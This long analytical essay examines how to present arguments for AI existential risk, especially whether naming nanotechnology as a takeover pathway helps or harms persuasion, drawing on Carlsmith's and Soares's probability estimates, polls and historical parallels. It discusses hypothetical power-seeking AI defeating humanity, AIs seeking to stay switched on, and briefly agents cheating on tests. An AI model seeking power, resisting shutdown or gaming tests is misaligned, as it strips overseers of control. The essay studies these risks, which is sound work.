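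The ideas are correlated, so leplen is right about much of this. Nearly all the most absurd ones need some undiscovered physics that an AI could exploit with ordinary equipment. If a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that such physics exists, then the chance that at least one of the ideas that depend on it works is at most 1%, however many there are. Similarly, having a dozen designs for molecular machinery instead of one adds little to the chance that any of them works, because they share most of their obstacles.

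The argument works much better for routes with different weaknesses. Rigging elections doesn't require new chemistry, and a defence against hackers won't stop a disease. The commenter with the hard drive also mentioned "hacking human minds", which is closer to leplen's examples of manipulation than to subatomic machinery. leplen's post relied on there being many ordinary routes to power, so the two agreed more about the form of the argument than about which routes it should include.

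### Carlsmith's six steps and Soares's reply

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on a whole argument for AI risk. Carlsmith, the philosopher for whom diamondoid bacteria had made the danger feel unreal, divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
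|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at some important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
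| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions a weapon. He listed ways an AI might gain power, including hacking, money, hired labour, political influence and new technology, but only as illustrations, and he warned that the list would sound "science-fiction-y". He included it partly to show how many obstacles an AI would face, the opposite of Yudkowsky's purpose in citing nanotechnology.

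In Carlsmith's scheme, nanotechnology would matter mostly to the fifth premise, whether an AI that seeks power goes on to defeat everyone. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 100% would raise his total risk estimate from 5% to about 13%, the maximum for anyone who accepts his other five numbers. If a listener thinks the risk is lower than the speaker does, it may well be because she doubts that AIs will seek power at all, and more detail about nanobots won't address that doubt.

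The total is also less precise than it looks. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that even 10% was much too low. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-premise version of the argument, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares put the same premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives about 77%.

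Soares argued that part of the gap came from the "multi-stage fallacy". People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give every step a probability somewhere near 50%, so an argument with n steps gets a probability of about 1 in 2^n. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Splitting the same argument into more steps would then lower the estimate even with no new evidence.

Soares suggested treating the case for survival the same way, by listing its requirements and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who assigned these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares said that these weren't his own numbers, and that he was using them to show that either outcome looks unlikely when its case is presented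 as a list of requirements.

Carlsmith agreed that this could happen, and had already warned about it in the report. But he pointed out that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The right number of steps depends on the subject, so shortening an argument isn't enough to fix it. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since it might survive with only two.

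Soares's post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published under his username So8res (2022), argued at greater length that survival is unlikely. He listed over a dozen things that have to go right. For example, a leading organisation has enough time to make its AI safe, its staff can tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody leaks the technology to less careful rivals. He considered ruin disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures could be fatal, and therefore put its probability above 90%.

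Soares dealt fairly with the shared-cause problem by admitting that the items on his list are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably do better at the others, so he could not push the chance of survival towards zero just by listing more problems. The chance of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

But Soares's list leaves out a step. The physicist who objected to "diamondoid bacteria" replied that Soares had treated an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. In Soares's illustration, humanity fails to meet at least one of the three conditions 77.5% of the time. The risk is also 77.5% if a rogue AI then always wins, but it falls to 31% if the AI wins only 40% of the time, which was Carlsmith's estimate for a similar step.

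Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, defended the missing premise without naming a weapon. He argued that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. Humans had played the board game Go for 2,500 years when the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after about three days of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, makes a related argument that an AI could outperform humans through speed, mathematical ability or any of several other advantages, each of which would be enough alone. Both arguments support the claim that an AI would be better at thinking, but the physicist was asking whether better thinking would be enough to win.

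A named pathway can strengthen the argument on that question. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said that nanotechnology and biotechnology, especially combined with almost unlimited hacking, seem uniquely frightening, and that stories of AI takeover "get harder to tell" without them. Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics were easily sufficient. Most of these are separate routes, but a sceptic could say that they all assume intelligence can overcome nearly any practical obstacle. Her doubts about one would then apply to the others.

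### How people judge detail

People don't usually multiply probabilities when they hear a scenario. In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken and bright woman who had studied philosophy. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. According to *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024), 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

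Expertise gives little protection against this error. *From is to ought, and back* describes a similar result with doctors. Most of them thought a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both breathlessness and weakness on one side of the body than to have the weakness.

The main objection is that people may have understood the question differently. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the popular answer reasonable. But *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* cites an experiment by Moro in which the error remained common even when the options spelled out that reading. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that experiments that remove the likely sources of confusion bring the error rate down from over 80% to between 10% and 50%.

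*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that paying participants or giving them feedback reduced the error only when the researchers also simplified the problem. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* questions whether most of these answers are mistakes.

Audiences can also misread a scenario. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007) wrote that people who tell detailed stories about the future usually mean "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein*, for example, vividly illustrates the danger of reckless experiments, though nobody expects its plot to come true. The same commenter warned that some readers will mistake the invented details for the claim itself, as many did with the nanobots.

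A detail can also inform people. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group gave a higher figure for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Neither group saw the other's question, so they can't have misread one option by comparing it with the other. Another commenter suggested that the first group might not have thought of Poland, in which case their mistake was a failure of imagination that the detail corrected.

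Tversky and Derek Koehler developed this into a general account, support theory, in 1994. They proposed that the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how it is described. A description that lists particular cases usually gets a higher estimate than one that doesn't, because the list brings to mind cases that people might otherwise overlook. "An AI defeats humanity by hacking, disease, robots or some other means" should therefore seem more likely than "an AI defeats humanity", although the two cover the same possibilities.

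In 2004, however, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing untypical examples could lower the estimate. Most people would presumably consider self-copying diamond machines a very untypical example of a danger. A third commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that each "or" makes a claim more probable, but that after a long list of them an onlooker will say "Now you're just guessing".

One common explanation of the Linda result would also account for why people react so differently to nanotechnology. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, people often judge how likely two things are to both be true by taking something like a weighted average of their probabilities, when they should multiply them. Suppose a nanotechnology enthusiast and a chemist both think there is a 30% chance that a hostile AI could win. The enthusiast thinks it 80% likely that the AI would use nanotechnology.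 A simple average of 30% and 80% is 55%, so adding nanotechnology makes the story seem more likely to him. The chemist thinks it only 2% likely, so her average falls to 16%. The correct answers are 24% and 0.6%, both below 30%.

If people do average, adding a weak argument to a strong one can make the whole case less convincing. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found in 2012 that people would pay less for a music player with a free song than for the player alone, although those offering it expected the song to help. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2011 that people who heard one weak reason to expect an outcome sometimes thought it less likely than people who heard no reason at all, probably because they focused on the weak reason and forgot about better ones. Citing nanotechnology could weaken the case for AI risk in the same way, even if it didn't reduce listeners' trust in the speaker,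 which was leplen's main concern.

None of these experiments was about AI, and only tests of actual AI-risk messages can show how large the effects are in that setting. But the experiments suggest that the same detail can make an argument more persuasive to one audience and less persuasive to another, and that a speaker who already believes in the detail is a poor judge of which will happen.

A detail that people can verify should raise everybody's estimate of how likely a claim is. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* showed this with a 180-digit number, first claiming that it had a factor beginning with 2 and then giving the factor. To take a smaller number, most people can't tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime, but anyone can check that it equals 83 × 97. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the detail changes what the reader knows. Naming a pathway can have the same effect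 if the listener can check it. A doubtful listener can look up AISI's hacking tests, but few people can check a sketch of a nanofactory.

### Stating a pathway without overclaiming

A speaker who mentions nanotechnology should make its role in the argument clear. "Only if" marks a required step, "for example" marks an illustration, and "at least" marks a lower bound. In the 2022 scenario, repeating "could" or "might" throughout the story would have reminded readers that it was labeled a "lower bound".

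She should also grade each step separately, because a single figure for the whole story hides which part is weak. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is a useful model. It restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, such as that some AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones and that some of those AIs will seek power, so readers can judge each on its own evidence. The same approach to the 2022 scenario gives this:

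| Step | What people have done so far |
|---|---|
| Design proteins that do chosen jobs | Done for some jobs, with the help of AI |
| Get a company to make them | An ordinary commercial service |
| Turn the proteins into a factory that positions other molecules | Nobody has done it |
| Use that factory to make stiff machines that copy themselves | Nobody has done it, and experts disagree about whether anyone could |
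| Spread the machines unnoticed and kill everyone at once | Nobody has the machines to try it with |

The pathway fails if any one step fails, but a reader who averages the plausibility of the steps may think the whole pathway likely because the first two are the easiest to believe. Soares himself told Carlsmith that an AI that got 90% of the way to a working design would not get 90% of the effect. Carlsmith was less sure, since the first aeroplanes were useful starting points even though they flew only a few hundred feet. An unfinished nanofactory might also give an AI something valuable, but it wouldn't produce the outcome the pathway describes.

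Citing several pathways is better than citing one, if they don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Three or four are probably enough, because a longer list starts to sound like guessing. Citing several also helps with policy. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the strongest AIs to governments and trusted companies might keep them from criminals, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. Someone who has heard only one scenario may support a remedy without noticing how it affects other dangers.

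The claim about AI and the claim about the technology need separate sentences. "A superintelligence would build nanobots and kill us" combines the claim that a superintelligence would defeat people with the claim that nanobots are possible. If the two are separate, a listener who rejects the claim about nanobots can still accept the one about superintelligence, and the speaker loses only an example.

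The argument should also use terms that readers can look up in other people's work. A search for "molecular manufacturing" or "mechanosynthesis" finds Drexler's work and his critics, whereas a search for "diamondoid bacteria" at first found only Yudkowsky's own use of the term.

### The 2022 scenario in three sentences

A version that follows these rules might read:

An AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with our survival, could probably find a way to defeat us, for example by hacking, engineering diseases or taking over automated factories. It might also develop molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that place molecules precisely and copy themselves, and use it to kill everyone at once. People can already design proteins and order them from a company, but nobody has used proteins to build a factory for such machines, and scientists disagree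 about whether anyone could. Molecular manufacturing is only an illustration, so if it turns out to be impossible, the other routes remain.

A defender of the original would probably object most to losing the lower bound, since the new version presents nanotechnology as something that might not work. Anyone who has studied *Nanosystems* and finds it convincing can change "might also" to "could at least" in the new version and drop its last sentence, but they then have to defend the technology.

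The defender might also find "probably" far too weak. The rules only require the speaker to state each claim with the confidence she has in it, so Yudkowsky could write "almost certainly" in the first sentence and leave the doubts about molecular manufacturing in the second.

The new version is also less frightening and easier to argue with. It begins with dangers that people already know how to fight, which raises Yudkowsky's worry about film plots again. It doesn't convey how suddenly the end might come, either. A defender who believes in the one-week schedule could add a fourth sentence saying so and noting that other people's guesses range up to well over a year.

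## How audiences respond to speculative pathways

No experiment seems to have compared people's reactions to the 2022 scenario with and without nanotechnology, or their reactions to nanotechnology with their reactions to any other pathway. But researchers have tested other messages about AI risk on the public and, in one small trial, on AI experts. Their results give a rough idea of how much a short text can influence people and which dangers they respond to.

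### Eleven arguments and 500 Americans

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of Americans from 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. Across the polls, these initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Participants then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. In the main poll, which had 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

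The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, while those about AIs as a rival species or as hostile agents did less well. One of the most successful, "catastrophic tools", appears to be the same argument that *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out: some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and AI will both speed up their development and make them available to more people. Its example is nuclear weapons. In 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A surge of intelligent effort might uncover several such dangers in quick succession.

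These participants don't seem to have minded hearing about dangerous inventions. Nanotechnology could illustrate the "catastrophic tools" argument, but the AI in the 2022 scenario is also a hostile agent, and arguments about hostile agents were less successful.

The ranking is very shaky, however, and AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "scrappy". Only about 45 people read each argument. If individual estimates typically moved 15 points up or down, the average for a single argument would have a margin of error of about 4 points, over three times the average effect. The pollsters had also included a fake argument, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

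In the first of the four polls, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. A speaker who follows the advice to admit that nobody has built a nanofactory, and that scientists disagree about whether anyone could, may therefore persuade fewer people of the danger than one who leaves out these doubts. But she may earn more trust, which the poll didn't measure.

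### What would make people act

A listener can accept that a risk is real and still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

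Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups.

The gap between the weapons of mass destruction and extinction themes may be a small point in favour of naming a pathway, since such weapons are a means of killing people and extinction is an outcome. But people already know what a nuclear bomb does. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody has any experience to compare with swarms of nanomachines taking them apart, and that people engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Their argument comes from general psychology, since none of the six themes was nanotechnology.

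A forced ranking also can't show that a message puts people off, because one message has to come last even if they all help. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public, so the study measured willingness to campaign, not belief. A scientist deciding whether to work on AI safety might respond quite differently.

The same study speculates that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in that they can hear that they may die and then do something useful about it. If so, a speaker who joined the field because of an alarming argument is a poor judge of what will move her audience.

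### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics object that extinction scenarios draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. A control group read no headlines. The other participants each read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

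People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently worry less about immediate harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop. Respondents in general thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

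This is good evidence that an individual reader can worry about both at once. Institutions may behave differently, because a funder can't spend the same grant on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The headlines were about extinction in general, so the experiments also can't show whether a stranger pathway would have had a larger or smaller effect.

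### What the public says

Polls usually compare AI with other dangers and seldom compare AI pathways with each other. In April 2023, for example, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults which threats to human existence they thought most likely. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer to comparing pathways. It reports a survey in which 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from discrimination and job losses to terrorist weapons, an arms race and extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that both experts and the public think catastrophic risks from AI are unlikely.

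Researchers know more about why people reject a warning that names no pathway. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction. Among those who disagreed, many said other threats were more urgent, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought people would keep it under control. Only 5% said AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough.

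Naming a pathway could most obviously help persuade that last group, whose members doubt what an AI could do. Hearing about nanobots won't change the mind of someone who thinks climate change is more urgent. But people volunteered these reasons, so the 23.4% may include some who would have asked how the AI was supposed to do it.

### AI experts

The claim that citing nanotechnology damages credibility is mainly about scientists, and there is less evidence about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the closest thing to a test. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read a randomly assigned short text, and rated the statements again.

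The first of the four texts was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The second came from Bill Joy's 2000 Wired essay, which warned about nanotechnology among other things. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth, the baseline, was an ordinary magazine article on AI misuse that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI.

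The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the differences between the texts were large enough to distinguish from chance. They liked Russell's text best. Field describes Joy's text as a warning about "other technologies" but doesn't say how much of the excerpt dealt with nanotechnology.

This is very weak evidence that Joy's text did no harm. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If their opinions of the texts varied about as much as their other answers, Field was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least a full point on the five-point scale. Field would probably have missed a loss of trust half that size, which would still matter a great deal to a speaker.

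Before reading anything, 43% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 42% that superhuman AI is too far off to be worth worrying about, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the selection of written comments that Field published, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two complained of naive extrapolation from past trends. Another thought the top misconception was that AIs would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. None of the published comments mentioned nanotechnology.

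AI experts who dismiss the risk don't usually seem to have nanotechnology in mind. However, nine in ten of the people Field wrote to didn't reply, and they presumably included anyone the subject had thoroughly put off.

Field thinks unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety.

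Interviews suggest that style is also a problem. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about risk and, according to Field, found that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. An argument that depends on molecular machinery takes these readers outside their field. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, another interview study from 2022, quotes a humanities scholar on the vivid stories in popular books about superintelligence. The scholar enjoyed them and found them easy to talk about, but didn't think this showed "where the greatest risk lies".

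When experts choose among pathways, they favour the ones that researchers can already study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who each picked the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. The five-year horizon also excludes nanotechnology for nearly everyone, including many who believe in it.

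All of these people study AI. leplen was worried about chemists and materials scientists, and no survey of their reactions has come to light.

### Editors, scholars and lawmakers

In 2023 some influential editors dismissed extinction warnings even when they didn't mention nanotechnology. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week later the Washington Post called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments at the edge of tech culture, and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. These are the reactions leplen predicted, but the quoted objections are to the whole subject of extinction risk.

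Bareis and colleagues make a more careful version of the complaint. They apply to AI a criticism that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made in 2007 of speculative writing on the ethics of nanotechnology, which he described as a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer begins by saying that if some technology arrives, certain dangers follow. A few pages later the writer drops the "if" and discusses the dangers as though they were on their way. A scenario that moves from mail-order proteins to the death of everyone without a "might" follows the same pattern.

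There are no known experiments on policymakers either, so the only evidence is what they have done. Von der Leyen's speech repeated a warning that named no pathway. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for some harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing alarmist and cite critics who think such proposals steer American policy towards speculative threats. These cases show that extinction warnings can reach lawmakers without mentioning nanotechnology, but not whether mentioning it would have made lawmakers less receptive.

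### AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

We can compare reactions to two works from 2025 that tell the story of AI takeover differently. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April, gives dates and describes how AI companies gradually hand over control to systems they don't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September, argues the general case first, then tells one takeover story as an example.

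Scott Alexander reviewed the book for Astral Codex Ten. He had worked on *AI 2027*, which competes with the book, and says he joined that project because its stories about superintelligence didn't sound like bad science fiction. He wants such a story to feel "eerily normal" given the technologies in it. He thought the book's story failed this test because it includes stolen cryptocurrency, smuggled copies of the AI, engineered cancers and human helpers who think the AI is their boyfriend. He wrote that each twist gives readers another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy.

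He did not complain about nanotechnology. In his summary, the AI dispenses with humans once it has enough automated factories or invents nanotechnology, "whichever happens faster". He objected most to an invented computing method that lets the AI become much smarter overnight, which he thought rigged the story in favour of a sudden takeover. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a method likely, it is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should spend more time defending it, and if they don't, they should have left it out. A speaker could apply the same test to nanotechnology.

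Other critics objected to other things.

| Critic | Work | Main target | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | The book | An unexplained computing method and too many twists | Story form |
| The newsletter post *AI 2027* | *AI 2027* | Biological weapons and drones | Technology |
| El Louadi | Both | The chain from self-improving AI to lethal goals | Core argument |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Both | Messages about death and exponential growth, which people resist or misjudge | Effect on the public |

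*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step of an argument in which an AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have goals that kill people. El Louadi traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom in 2014. Telling a more realistic story or choosing a different weapon would not answer his objections. *AI 2027* has a sober style, but the newsletter still criticized it.

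None of the four critics made nanotechnology their main target, possibly because the book had mostly moved it to its online supplement. Four critics are too few to show what reviewers in general thought.

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI, if companies develop it largely unhindered, will cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

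That rise looks larger than it was because people chose from seven broad ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

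The audience was far from typical, as its agreement with the 22-word statement shows.

| Audience | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|
| American adults, polled by Rethink Priorities | 59% |
| American voters, polled by YouGov in July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
| The audience at Soares's talk, before it | 93% |
| The same audience, after it | 96% |

The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. The survey had no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and some respondents may have felt they ought to give higher numbers after the talk. It is still fair evidence that an hour of explanation can shift the views of interested newcomers more than AI Impacts' single argument shifted the views of strangers. It did not separate the effects of different parts of the argument, so it doesn't show what any pathway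 contributed.

### Nuclear winter

Among disputes over other hazards, nuclear winter is the closest parallel, because scientists publicised a worst case before they could test it well. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in the journal Science that smoke from burning cities could block most sunlight and cool the land to between −15 and −25 °C. Sagan had already described the danger that October in Parade, an American Sunday magazine. The model in the Science paper treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out winds and most of the warming effect of the oceans.

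Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling, and people started to talk about "nuclear autumn". In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might harm harvests in South Asia. The smoke didn't rise high enough and the effects stayed regional, which gave sceptics an example that anyone could understand.

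The science changed again from 2007, when Alan Robock, Owen Toon and others used modern climate models to study the effects of nuclear war. They found that smoke could stay in the upper atmosphere for years, so even a regional nuclear war might damage harvests around the world. Researchers still argue about how much smoke burning cities would produce.

Better models changed experts' minds about nuclear winter in both directions, and Sagan's fame did not settle the question for them. Experts have no equivalent models for nanotechnology, because nobody has run a credible simulation of a whole nanofactory. But the dispute over nuclear winter did little damage to the case against nuclear war, since bombs and fallout were bad enough without the cold. Nanotechnology is a similar addition to the case for AI risk when a speaker can cite other routes to catastrophe.

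The public may have responded less to an unfamiliar climate theory than to destruction they could already picture. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, among the works that mobilised people. They attribute its success to memory, since viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. However, the film was broadcast only three weeks after Sagan's article, so it is hard to separate their effects.

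### Asteroids

Asteroid impact had the opposite history. Few people ever doubted the physics, but people found the danger funny, and astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids complained about the "giggle factor". In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact killed the dinosaurs, and by the early 1990s geologists had linked it to a buried crater in Mexico.

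In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. Hollywood released two films about killer impacts that year, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, but the search went ahead. In 2013 a rock about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured over a thousand people. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

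People came to take the risk of asteroid and comet impacts seriously mainly because they saw a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. It also helped that the remedy was cheap and its progress was easy to count. The association with science fiction evidently didn't prevent this once people had seen an impact. The crater evidence was already strong before 1994, so seeing an impact probably convinced politicians more than it convinced geologists.

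The closest AI equivalent to a small asteroid impact is this year's break-in at Hugging Face. The comparison is imperfect because large and small asteroids obey the same laws, so physicists can calculate how much worse a large impact would be. No known law lets researchers predict in the same way whether agents cheating on a test will lead to a superintelligence that kills everyone. There is even less to observe in molecular nanotechnology. A company has put a few pairs of carbon atoms in place, but there has been no accident or weapon.

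### What the years after 2022 can show

Defenders of citing nanotechnology could point out that concern about AI risk gained a lot of support while Yudkowsky was using the example. *AGI Ruin* came out in June 2022 and his TIME article in March 2023. By the end of 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed the extinction statement, and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

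But in the meantime, in November 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and millions of people found that they could talk to a computer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers this as the simpler explanation for the growth in concern. It suggests that ChatGPT drew interest and money to AI and that faster development then made people worry, whereas the critics it answers say that talk of extinction created the excitement and investment. If the paper is right, the standing of AI risk would have risen with or without nanobots, and the example may have helped a little, done nothing, or done harm that ChatGPT more than made up for.

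Whether a pathway succeeds also depends on what a speaker means by success. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that *AI 2027* got attention, but doubt that it led many people to act. Soares's talk persuaded some of its audience, but this did not improve the book's standing among AI researchers. The Nature editorial came out when the subject was getting more attention than ever, and its editors wanted it to get less. A vivid pathway could plausibly attract attention but damage standing. In that case, people who measure success by newspaper coverage would reach the opposite conclusion about the same scenario from people who measure it by support among professors.

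Alexander noticed that his friends disagree about how to present AI risk. Moderates in AI safety think that a cautious message keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks that the public is tired of cautious messages and would respond to a blunt one. Each side would give its message anyway, out of honesty, but "coincidentally" also believes that it is better publicity. Both could be right about their intended audiences, but neither has tested its belief.

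Alexander's best evidence for MIRI's side is a very long Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote to teach people how to reason. Alexander advised against it at the time, but hundreds of thousands of people read it, and he still meets students at MIT who admit in private that it brought them into AI safety. This counts against the fear that eccentric material drives away everyone with technical ability, though Alexander doesn't get to meet the readers who were put off.

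### The missing experiment

A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers would write four versions of one short argument for AI risk, each naming nanotechnology, an engineered disease, hacking, or no pathway. They would randomly assign each reader a version, then ask how likely the danger was and whether the reader would trust the writer on another scientific subject. The second question, which leplen raised, is missing from all the studies above.

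The number of people needed depends on how large the loss of trust is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a share p₁ of readers who trust the writer to a share p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If nanotechnology cut the share from 50% to 20%, 36 readers of each version would be enough. If it cut the share only from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 1,560. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more members of the public than that several times over, so a public test of all four versions is well within reach.

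A study of scientists could detect the larger effect but almost certainly not the smaller one. At Field's response rate of one in ten, comparing just two versions would take about 720 emails to chemists for the larger effect and about 31,000 for the smaller. Chemists who had already decided that the subject was nonsense would be the least likely to answer, and they are the people leplen was worried about.
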